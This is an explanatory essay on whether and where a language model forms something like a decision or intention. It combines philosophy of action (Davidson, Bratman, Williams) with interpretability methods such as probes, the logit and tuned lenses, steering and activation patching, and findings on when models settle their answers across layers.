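# Where a language model forms something like a decision or intention

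## What does it mean to ask where a language model decides?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their replies by repeating that computation, one piece at a time. The philosophy of action studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Many philosophers explain this difference in terms of intentions. Someone who raises her arm intends to raise it, while a sleeper whose arm twitches intends nothing. Whether anything in a language model plays the part of an intention is a question for both fields, but answering it requires first specifying which state or event in the model might play that part.

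A decision is the event in which an agent settles what to do. An intention is the resulting state, which then guides the agent's action. Both are so familiar in people that we rarely ask where they occur, but in a language model it is hard to know where to look for them, as one short rhyme shows.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their own company, Anthropic, for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word rhymes with "grab it" and fits the carrot in the first line. The model may have decided on "rabbit" at the very end, after writing the other six words of the line. It may instead have decided at the line break, before writing any of them. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of "rabbit"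 there, but those signs alone don't show that the model had decided to use the word. It is also possible that the model never made a decision, and that the line is a series of separate predictions that only looks planned.

### The causal theory of action

Which of these answers is right depends partly on what a decision has to do. The most common starting point is the causal theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes its simplest form as the view that something is an intentional action done for reasons if and only if the right mental states and events cause it in the right way.

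In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of belief and desire would make sense of the trip, but only the haircut was his reason for going. Donald Davidson, who gave the causal theory of action its modern form in 1963, argued that only causation can account for this difference. On his view, the haircut was Larry's reason because only that belief and desire caused him to go.

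Most later versions add an intention. Larry could want a haircut for weeks, and know where Gus's shop is, without leaving the house. He sets off once he intends to go. In this version, which the philosopher David Velleman called the standard story of action, desire and belief together cause an intention, and the intention causes the body's movements.

Location matters because of the words "in the right way." Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. To distinguish an intentional action from this kind of accident, we have to trace how the reasons led to the intention, which requires knowing where the intention forms.

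Engineers train language models to predict the next token, but it does not follow that prediction is all that goes on in them, or that looking for a decision there is pointless. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores the later training that fits a model for conversation. They are right about the fallacy, but exposing it does not establish that there is a decision to find. Establishing that requires knowing something about how the model works internally.

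### How a language model produces text

Before text enters the network, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split depends on the model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network then turns each token into a long list of numbers. At first the list is the same wherever the token occurs, so "it" starts with the same list in every sentence.

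The lists pass through a stack of layers, and every layer revises them. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. Each layer revises the lists in two steps. In the step called attention, each position in the text takes in information from the activations at its own and earlier positions, weighted by relevance, but never from later ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the activation at "it" to take in information from "class". The other step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.

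After the last layer, the network converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The result is a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token *n*)

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the tokens to these probabilities. The network outputs only the probabilities, and a separate procedure outside the network then picks one token. Usually it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities (or some adjusted version of them), which is called sampling. It can also take the most likely token every time, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the couplet, so "rabbit" was not chosen by chance. The system then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a reply of two hundred tokens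 takes two hundred forward passes.

The text that a user supplies, the prompt, goes through the same layers. Its tokens are already given, so the model does not have to choose them. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the network can process them in parallel because they are all available at once. It cannot generate new tokens in parallel, since each one depends on the one before it. The network also computes a next-token prediction at every position of the prompt, even where the next token is already there. The philosophy graduate students whom Lincroft and colleagues introduced to these methods found this confusing, which is understandable because a chat window shows only the reply. When the model continues a prompt, only the prediction at the prompt's last position is used.

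The distinction matters for claims about when a model decides. The model computes the activations at the prompt's positions before it produces its first token. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the answer is already present in the activations at the end of the prompt, it was present before the model wrote any of that reasoning.

The written token carries over from one round to the next, but so does other information. The attention step at each new position draws on earlier positions, and the system stores what attention needs from them, at every layer, to avoid computing it again. For one common design of model with 70 billion parameters, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) puts this store at roughly 320 kibibytes per token, whereas the token itself is only a few letters. A state that formed at the line break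 of a couplet can therefore still affect the last word of the next line, about seven tokens later, without any trace of it in the words between. The store only saves computation, since the text and the network's fixed weights (the numbers set in training) determine everything in it, and a system that discarded it could rebuild it from those.

### Depth and position

"Where" can therefore mean either how deep in the layers something happens or at which position in the text. The layers and positions form a grid, with tokens along one side, layers along the other, and an activation in every cell.

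At a single position, computation moves through the layers within one forward pass. A student of Lincroft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and looked at which tokens the intermediate activations were closest to. "Steward" ranked high for several of them, but the top token at the last layer was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". Asking about depth here means asking at which layer the model settled on "copilot", and whether "steward" was ever a serious candidate or only a passing association.

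Movement along the text takes many forward passes when the model is generating. The question about "rabbit" is mostly about position in the text, that is, whether the model settled on the word at the line break, at "like", or at the final word. Position and layer are easy to confuse because "early" can mean either a low layer or a position far back in the text. A model might settle on each word in its lowest layers without representing any later word, or it might represent a word ten tokens ahead, but only in its upper layers.

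The design of the network also limits how cells can affect one another. An activation can depend only on lower layers, at its own position and earlier ones. Later positions can therefore use the activation at the line break, ignore it or override its effect, but nothing the model writes later can change it. Information that first appears in a high layer at one position can pass through attention only to still higher layers at later positions. It can return to the bottom layer only through the token that the system picks and feeds back in. Writing a word therefore reports what went on inside the model and also makes the outcome available to every layer of the next pass.

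A decision, if there is one, could be spread over several positions and a range of layers rather than held in a single cell, just as nobody expects a human decision to sit in one neuron. The grid is still useful because all the experiments involve reading or changing particular parts of it.

### Probes, steering and patching

Most of the evidence comes from three methods, and many disputes about what a model has "already decided" arise because people rely on different ones.

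A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammatical number. Researchers record the activations at some layer for many sentences with singular and plural subjects, then train the probe to tell the two apart. If it succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the information, and researchers call that information decodable. A related method, the logit lens, needs no training. It takes the network's final step, which converts activations to token scores, and applies it at a middle layer. Researchers found "steward" this way.

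Being able to decode an answer from a network is weak evidence of a decision, because the network may never use that information. Lincroft and colleagues caution that a logit lens reading can show a token at layer 10 that later layers overwrite, and can miss information the model relies on. A probe may also detect something other than what it was meant to. Millière and Buckner describe work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements, so they had not learned to detect truth in general.

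Steering goes further, because it changes the activations. Researchers add a direction to them, that is, a fixed list of numbers that stands for some concept, and watch what happens to the output. Lindsey and colleagues worked with features, patterns in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence that an unwritten step, from Dallas to Texas, helps to produce the answer. (Their way of finding features has limits of its own, and they reckon that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

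The weakness of steering is that a strong enough intervention may make the model do something it would never have done unaided. To turn a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features at six times their usual activation, a strength they themselves call unnatural. Steering establishes that a certain kind of state can control the output, but not how much it does so in an ordinary run.

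Activation patching stays closer to the model's natural range. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which leads the model to answer "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which leads it to answer "Rome". When they copied the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 of the Eiffel Tower run into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model answered "Paris". In this setting, the copied activation was enough to produce the other answer. Researchers usually repeat the operation over many layers and positions, which yields something like a map of where the difference between two prompts affects the output.

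*Information Flow Routes* (2024) points out that activation patching results depend on the pair of prompts, so a patch between a Paris prompt and a Rome prompt shows only what differs between the two runs. The same paper warns that when researchers disable one component, later components can make up for the loss. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the information may have been elsewhere, or later components may have compensated. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions. Some of the corruptions also seemed to push models into abnormal behaviour.

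There is also a stranger trap, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) sets out. It arises when researchers patch along one direction within an activation and leave the rest alone. Call the activation in the source run *a*, the one in the target run *b*, and the direction *v*, with length one. The patch replaces *b* with

*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*

so that the result matches the source run along *v*. Now suppose that *v* is an equal mixture of two directions, *d* and *s*. The runs differ along *d*, but nothing later in the network responds to *d*. Along *s* the runs are the same, though a change there would alter the output. The difference along *d* makes the bracket non-zero, and the patch then adds a multiple of the whole of *v*, including its *s* part. The output changes. It looks as if *v* carries the information that the model uses to tell the two prompts apart,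 when in fact the patch has woken a dormant direction with a difference that the model ignores. Patching a whole activation avoids this particular illusion, since the two runs agree along *s* and the swap brings in nothing new there.

On the account that Millière and Buckner favour, a state must carry information about something to represent it, and the system must use that information. Probes test whether the state carries the information, while interventions such as steering and patching test whether the system uses it, so the better studies use both. A state that passes both tests could still be either a forecast of the next line or a plan for it, so we need a philosophical account of what else an intention must do before experiments can test for one.

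### The candidates

Four states or events have some claim to be the place where a language model decides:

- An answer may take shape partway up the layers, at a single position, before the forward pass is complete.
- In a model that reasons in writing, a probe may be able to read the final answer from the activations before the chain of thought begins.
- The model may represent a word that it has yet to reach, as with "rabbit" at the line break, and compose the words in between to lead up to it.
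- The choice may happen when the sampling procedure picks a token and the system writes it into the text.

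## What must a state do to count as an intention?

Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to count as an intention, and have disagreed about whether intentions are states at all. Davidson denied that intentions are states in a 1963 paper and changed his mind in a 1978 paper, both reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### The 1963 view: a belief and a pro attitude

Larry went to the barber because of a desire and a belief. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson called such a pair a primary reason. It consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately loose term that covers desires, urges, moral principles and a sense of duty. It even covers a lifelong craving to drink a can of paint, which a man might give in to without ever thinking it worth doing.

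Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and lights up the room. Without knowing it, he also warns a prowler that he is at home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he warned the prowler. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "rabbit" in the couplet about the carrot, it also completes a rhyme and ends a line. A state directed at completing the rhyme need not be directed at "rabbit".

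Suppose James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother. In 1963 Davidson held that the phrase "the intention of pleasing his mother" describes the churchgoing more fully, by giving James's reason for it, and does not name a state, event or disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theory reductive, since the word "intention" picks out nothing beyond the attitude, the belief and the action.

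If that is right, anyone who searches a network for its intentions should instead search for something like a pro attitude, something like a belief, and a causal route from these two to the written word. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break might be a stage on that route, but it wouldn't matter whether it was an intention.

### The 1978 view: an all-out judgement

In "Intending", Davidson changed his mind because of cases where someone intends to do something but has not begun to do it. If a man digs a pit with the intention of trapping a tiger, we can say that mentioning his intention only describes the digging. If he intends to trap a tiger but hasn't started digging, there is no digging to describe, so the intention has to be some state of his. Once Davidson accepted that the state exists in this case, he could not believe that it plays no part when the man starts to dig.

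He makes the same point about writing. Someone writing the word "action" puts down the "a" as the start of something longer. The writer's attitude to the rest of the word is almost the same as it was just before he started. So any action that takes time seems to involve the state we first noticed in the idle tiger hunter. A language model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum" is in an outwardly similar position after the first, so we can ask whether anything inside it corresponds to the writer's attitude.

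Davidson rejected the idea that forming an intention is like silently making oneself a promise or giving oneself an order, because promises and orders depend on public conventions, and a person who changes his mind owes himself no apology. Likewise, writing "I will answer B" in a chain of thought is not the same as forming an intention to answer B.

Intending is also not a kind of wanting. Davidson might want to go to London next week and be able to go, but not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. He traced the difference to the form of the judgement each attitude expresses. Suppose a taste for sweets were the judgement that every act of eating something sweet is desirable, and a fear of poison were the judgement that every act of eating something poisonous is undesirable. Then eating a poisonous sweet would be both desirable and undesirable, and two sensible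 attitudes would contradict each other.

His cure was to weaken both judgements. A desire corresponds to the judgement that an action is desirable *in so far as* it has some feature, such as being the eating of something sweet. He called this a prima facie judgement, and it leaves open whether to do the thing. An intention is an all-out judgement, which drops the "in so far as" and holds that the action is desirable in the light of everything the agent wants and believes. (Davidson asked readers to put no weight on the word "judgement". He classed intentions with desires, as pro attitudes, and not with opinions about matters of fact.)

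Davidson had expected intending to be easy to explain once he had explained intentional action. Instead, he found it the hardest of the notions he dealt with, and he came to think that the others depended on it. On this later view, an intention in a language model would be something beyond the considerations that favour one output or another. A network in which many features each raise the odds of a different word has many states that resemble prima facie judgements, but it is much less obvious that it contains an all-out judgement.

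### Intentions as parts of plans

Davidson's later view still treats an intention as a fairly weak commitment. He compared an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems best, given what the agent now believes. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, the agent has no general reason to do as he intended.

Michael Bratman thinks that this picture hides much of what intentions are for. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987), the standard statement of his alternative, treats intentions as elements of partial plans. *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a shorter version, starts with the question of why people form intentions ahead of time when they could wait and see. His answer is partly that we often have too little time to think at the moment of action, and partly that we have to coordinate with other people and with our own later activities.

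His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has settled on the flight, he does not keep reconsidering when to go home, and his wife can plan to meet him. He now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, or his plan will fail. His choice also has to be consistent with his other intentions. A limousine leaves in the afternoon, but he has arranged to see an old friend then, so he rules it out before comparing prices. He can still take a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed against cost. If he plans to take a cab at six, he will at least try to take one when he sees that it is six.

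The clearest difference between intentions and desires is that a rational person's intentions must be consistent. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that he can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. It would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both.

In the same paper, Bratman uses a video game to show how much this demand excludes. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand, and in each he tries to guide a missile into a target. He knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so he can't hit both. Each target is hard to hit, so it makes sense to try for both and improve his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to. Bratman says that he hit it intentionally. Yet he can't have intended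 to hit it. He was trying equally hard for target 2, so if he intended to hit one, he also intended to hit the other, and he knew those intentions were incompatible. Since the player is not being irrational, he had neither intention. Bratman concludes that a person who acts intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily the thing he does.

The result implies that a state could successfully steer a model's line towards "rabbit" without being an intention to write "rabbit", if the model were steering towards a rival word at the same time. The player is likewise guided towards each target without intending to hit it.

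Intentions also resist reconsideration, though some new information should reopen them. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. He has to think again if he learns that he can't get to the theatre, but not if he learns of one more point in favour of the play. Other cases fall in between, such as when the tickets cost more than he expected or he hears on the way that a string quartet is also playing. He might well choose differently if he rethought the evening, but rethinking takes time and can upset other plans that he has built around the theatre, so it may be reasonable to carry on. He can be right to go to the theatre even though he would also have been right to drop it if he had stopped to think. Whether people reconsider usually depends on habit rather than deliberation.

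The two philosophers disagree about how much authority an intention has. On the interim-report view, it has no more than the beliefs behind it, while on Bratman's view, having made up one's mind changes what it is reasonable to do next. Experiments on a language model can test for this difference. A state that shifts with every small change in the text would be an interim report at best, whereas a plan in Bratman's sense should persist through minor changes and be revised after major ones. It is unclear whether a language model has any use for such a plan, since Bratman explains people's need for plans by their shortage of time and their need to coordinate.

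### Deciding, and intentions for now and for later

Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, holds that deciding to do something is a momentary mental act of forming an intention to do it. Many intentions arise without any such act. Someone who has unlocked the same front door every evening for ten years intends to unlock it tonight, but was never unsure about it, so had nothing to decide. Davidson also allowed for this when he wrote of "coming to have an intention", a change that can be so slow or unnoticed that the agent can't say when it happened.

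Researchers who found an intention in a model would not necessarily have found a decision, since an intention could in principle form without any identifiable moment of decision. For example, an answer that builds up gradually over thirty layers could end as an intention. Sampling is sudden and determines which word appears, but it is a decision only if it produces an intention.

Intentions also differ in when they are to be carried out. I may intend to start my car now or later today. Bratman calls the first intention present-directed and the second future-directed. McDowell (2011) makes a related distinction between a prior intention and an intention in action. A prior intention comes before the act, which may never happen because the person forgets, changes her mind or runs into an obstacle. An intention in action is present while she acts. She can act intentionally on the spur of the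 moment, without a prior intention.

If an answer is already present before the chain of thought, or the word "rabbit" is present before the line it ends, that state could be an intention for later. An answer that forms within a single forward pass could only be a very brief intention for now. Bratman doubts that anyone can have a present-directed intention to do something instantaneous, since even starting a car takes a little time. He recommends studying intentions for later first, which is good advice for language models because a state that occurs only a few layers before the word it concerns is hard to distinguish from the last stage of computing the output. When there are several words in between, a researcher can check whether the state affects those words too.

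### Five marks for a language model

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, draws on this literature for criteria to apply to language models. His paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* (abstract on PhilPeople) surveys five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. In a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, titled *Iwan Williams*, he explains them as directive function, distance in time, degrees of abstraction, commitment and planning. He doesn't present them as a definition. If a state has some of these properties but not others, he thinks it may be more informative to say how it resembles an intention than to insist on a yes or no.

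Intentions differ from beliefs in having a directive function. Philosophers call the belief that there is beer in the fridge descriptive, because its function is to match what is in the fridge. An intention to put beer in the fridge is directive because its function is to change what is in the fridge to match the intention. If I open the door and find no beer, I drop the belief, but I keep the intention and go to the shop.

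This mark excludes beliefs, but desires also have it, and so, arguably, do motor representations, the states that guide movements such as reaching and grasping. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue against treating motor representations as a kind of intention. A directive state may also have to help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome while conditions inside or outside it vary, as Ward (2026) proposes. By that standard, a state that only raised the odds of "rabbit" in one fixed context would be a weak example of a directive state.

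The word "job" is ambiguous, as Williams discusses. In a thin sense, a state's function is whatever causal part it plays in producing behaviour, and steering and patching can test only for this. In a richer sense, which philosophers call proper function, it is what the state is there for, as the heart is there to pump blood because pumping blood helped the animal's ancestors. A language model writes nothing of its own while it is learning to predict existing text, so a state that arose because it helped with prediction might now direct the model's writing as a side effect. Training on text that the model itself produces could make directing the writing the state's proper function, so Williams thinks that some models may have states with this function while others do not.

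The state in a language model most likely to be mistaken for an intention is a prediction. Some philosophers have held that intending to do something is just believing, in a special way, that one will do it. Davidson replied with the case of a man who presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. The man may doubt throughout that he is succeeding, but if all ten come out legible, he has made them intentionally. Paul Grice, on the other side, described someone who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought he should have said he intended to go *if* he was not in prison. Davidson answered that one would have to add such conditions endlessly, and that the original statement was misleading but accurate.

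Davidson's strongest argument is that an intention and a prediction can concern the same act but rest on different grounds. A sailor sees a squall coming, wants to keep his boat from capsizing and believes that reefing the mainsail, which reduces its area, will prevent it. Those are his reasons for intending to reef the sail, but by themselves they are not evidence that he will do it. To predict what he would do, a passenger would need evidence about the sailor, such as whether he had noticed the squall.

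Prediction and intention are unusually hard to separate in a language model. Each token is drawn from the model's own probabilities, so a prediction of its own text helps to make itself true, but that doesn't make the prediction an intention. An actor convinced he will forget his lines may forget them because of that conviction, without intending to. Williams adds that a single representation might be descriptive while the model processes a prompt and directive while it generates text. If a user pasted in a finished couplet, a representation of the rhyme before the last word could only anticipate what the user had written, whereas the same representation could help to produce the rhyme if the model were writing the couplet itself.

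Distance in time and abstraction differ from the other marks because each is a range. People can intend to click their fingers immediately or to retire in their sixties. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone else may intend only to find a well-paid job, with no particular job in mind. Because all of these are intentions, neither mark can rule out a single state, but we can use both to assess the whole system. If a model only ever represented the exact next token, its states would cover a far narrower range than human intentions do.

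Commitment, where Williams thinks current models do worst, has two parts, settling and stability. If I want the chocolate cake and also want to lose weight, I settle the matter by forming the intention to eat the cake. Stability is the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman describes. A state could have either part without the other. Someone might settle firmly on the cake but reconsider a minute later, or stay torn between cake and diet for weeks.

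Settling on an outcome is different from making it likely. Bratman notes that his intention to start his car does not guarantee that he starts it, and the man with the carbon paper may have settled on making ten copies while expecting to get eight. A strong craving can make it almost certain that I will eat the cake before I have settled on anything. The sign that I have settled on eating it is that I stop weighing the alternatives and turn to the means, such as finding a plate.

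The last mark, planning, comes more or less directly from Bratman. If I intend to go on holiday next summer, I have to choose a place and buy tickets, and I can't accept an invitation for the same week. Williams notes that the marks depend on one another. An abstract intention leaves details to work out, which is a reason to plan, and nobody can usefully work out the details of a plan without some commitment to it.

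### Tests for the candidates

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn against methods that match a network's internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions, which they consider too fragile, and want to ground interpretation in behaviour. This is a good reason to check, wherever possible, what the model goes on to write as well as what a probe can read. A state that directs none of the model's behaviour is not an intention, however early it appears. Settling, stability and planning can come in degrees, and a state may meet one criterion well and another badly.

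- Does changing the state change what the model writes, in the way that the content of the state would lead us to expect?
- Does the state concern what the model will say, or what is true? Suppose a user tells the model to name the wrong capital of Texas. A belief that the capital is Austin should remain, while an intention to say "Austin" should not form.
- Does the state correct the text, or only predict it? Suppose researchers force an unexpected word into the middle of a line. A prediction should shift to whichever ending is now most likely. An intention should shape the remaining words so that the line still reaches the intended ending, if it can.
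- Once the state is present, do rival options drop out, or do they go on influencing the text?
- Does the state survive changes that have no bearing on it, and give way when its goal becomes impossible or pointless?
- Does the state lead the model to take the steps that its goal requires, and to avoid those that would conflict with it?

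## Does the model settle its answer partway through the layers?

In a model with 32 layers, the answer to a question might already be fixed by layer 20, with the remaining layers only carrying it to the output. Researchers can check for this with the logit lens, the method that revealed "steward" in the intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Reading a guess from a middle layer

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist published the logit lens in 2020, in a blog post titled *interpreting GPT*. The method relies on the fact that each layer adds something to the activation it receives and does not replace it. If *h*ₙ is the activation that enters layer *n*, and *F*ₙ is the update that the layer computes, then

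*h*ₙ₊₁ = *h*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*h*ₙ)

The activation at the top is therefore *h*ₙ plus the updates from layer *n* and every layer after it. The network rescales that sum and multiplies it by a grid of numbers, *W*, to get a score for every token. The logit lens leaves out the remaining updates and converts *h*ₙ straight away:

scores at layer *n* = Norm(*h*ₙ) *W*

The token with the highest score is the provisional guess at that layer.

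In the post, nostalgebraist applied the lens to GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive", to make "autoregressive". After "model with 175", later layers changed an early guess of "million" to a comma, though the abstract has "billion". The guesses often came close to the final output well before the last layer, but not always. When a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers.

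The logit lens works badly on some models, because their middle layers encode information differently from the top one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no interpretable guesses before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer, a grid of numbers *A*ₙ and a list *b*ₙ:

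scores at layer *n* = Norm(*A*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*ₙ) *W*

To train the translator, they ran the model on a large amount of text and adjusted *A*ₙ and *b*ₙ until the reading at layer *n* came as close as possible to the model's final output. They did not change the model. Because the target was the model's own output and not the correct answer, learning facts that the model lacks would not have brought the reading closer to the target.

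This training also limits what we can learn about decisions from the tuned lens. A reading at layer 10 is a forecast of the model's output, based on what that layer contains. A forecast can be accurate before anything is settled, just as you may be able to predict what a friend will order before she opens the menu.

We also can't read the logit lens's guesses as a record of someone gradually making up their mind. Belrose and colleagues showed that the lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final output does, and others less. Anyone who knew this bias could predict, on average, how the guesses at a middle layer would differ from the final output, whereas a rational person's beliefs don't drift in a direction that others can predict. The tuned lens has much less of this bias.

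### How often later layers overturn the leader

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track the leading guess through the layers of four open models as the models continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the leading guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the four models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the early leading guesses.

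The obvious explanation is that the first layers have gathered little information about the passage, and "the" is the best guess without context. A lens could also produce this pattern if its training favoured common words. To rule that out, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most common early guess.

Some words seem to settle early. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns and verbs. The model may be making easy decisions first, or "the" may just be its default guess. If the early layers predict "the" for almost any text, they will also predict it in the cases where it is the final prediction.

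*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "decision depth" for the earliest layer from which the model's final top guess stays in the lead. We can identify that layer only by checking that the top guess doesn't change in later layers. Activations from two runs could look equally settled at layer 15 even though the top guess stays the same in only one of them.

### From Dallas to Austin

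Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas through Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google with 34 layers. They used a newer relative of the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation by using the average effect of small changes at that layer on the output. These were the leading words at the last token of the prompt, "is":

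| Layer | Leading word |
|---|---|
| 14–17 | "federal", "capitol", "federal", "Illinois" |
| 18–23 | "city", later alternating with "Illinois" |
| 24 | "Washington" |
| 25 | "Texas" |
| 26–30 | "Dallas" |
| 31 to the output | "Austin" |

Illinois, Washington, Texas and Dallas each led in turn before Austin did. It is hard to believe that the model chose each of them, so leading is probably not the same as being chosen. Some of the leaders were more than noise, though. When Gemma gets questions of this kind wrong, it usually names the state or country, or repeats the city, and "Texas" and "Dallas" fit that pattern.

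"Austin" also took the lead long after the model had the information it needed. Zahedi and colleagues ran the same question about Oakland and copied single activations from that run into the Dallas run. Up to layer 24, copying the activation at the city's name changed the answer, and copying the one at "is" had no effect. From layer 25 on, the results were reversed. The activation at "is" therefore carried the information that determined the answer from layer 25, although "Austin" entered the top five only at layer 26 and took the lead at layer 31. The model settled on Austin at layer 25, 26 or 31, depending on the measure.

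Even when the lens ranks a word first in the right place, the model may not be using that word there to determine its answer. When the researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, the model answered "Sacramento". The same kind of swap at that position gave the new state's capital for 92 per cent of 40 pairs of American cities. At "is", where the lens ranks "Texas" first at layer 25, swapping it gave the new capital for at most 8 per cent, and in the Dallas example the model answered "California". So the "Texas" that the lens could read at "is" did not determine the answer there.

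### Choosing between A, B, C and D

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see whether rival answers drop out, because we know the rivals in advance. Gupta and colleagues found that in roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options (the letters A to D, or the words "positive" and "negative") rise to the top of the ranking. In the second half, which of them ranks first keeps changing. On average across film reviews, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" until the last layer.

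In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make the stronger claim that each model commits to an option at a fixed layer, defined as the one where the eventual answer climbs most in the ranking of the options. Using the logit lens on 100 questions from each of four tests, they usually found it at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 32 of 40 in the 2-billion-parameter Granite. On common-sense questions, logit-lens readings from Qwen were right 26 per cent of the time before layer 25, which is about chance, and 87 per cent from that layer on, compared with a final accuracy of 86 per cent.

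The result for Qwen looks like settling, since one answer takes the lead abruptly and almost always keeps it. The evidence for the other models is weaker. On the same questions, Llama went from 24 to 63 per cent at layer 18 but reached 80 per cent by the end, so later layers were still changing many answers. On a harder test, MMLU-Pro, its eventual answer ranked about second on average (1.97) at the supposed decision layer. The definition is also too broad, because every model must have some layer at which the answer climbs most, whether or not the model commits to anything there.

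The layer that causes an answer also differs from the layer where a lens first shows it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched activations between two versions of a question that had the right answer under different letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching at layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the letter, though the letter's probability rose most at layers 26 and 29. When they relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes favoured the usual letters, A to D, at first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers.

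Researchers often describe findings like these as showing where a model "commits". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses that word for what the logit lens shows, but notes that the lens is correlational, not causal. Even when the lens shows one option leading, the model may not have ruled out the others.

### A belief about the answer, or an intention to give it?

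Even if an answer settled for good at layer 25, it could be a belief that Austin is the capital rather than an intention to say "Austin". Someone answering honestly intends to say what they believe, so plain factual questions are a poor way to tell belief from intention.

Some of what happens in the middle layers looks more like recalling a fact than deciding what to say. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland. The model's top guess was "Poland" at layer 18, but the update from layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", where it stayed. When they inserted the same update while the model was reading "table mug free China" repeatedly, "Beijing" became the top guess, although the text contained no question about capitals. Across many countries, the capital became the top guess only 21 per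 cent of the time, but its rank improved on average from about tenth to third. This suggests that the update turns a country into its capital regardless of the question, as looking up a fact would.

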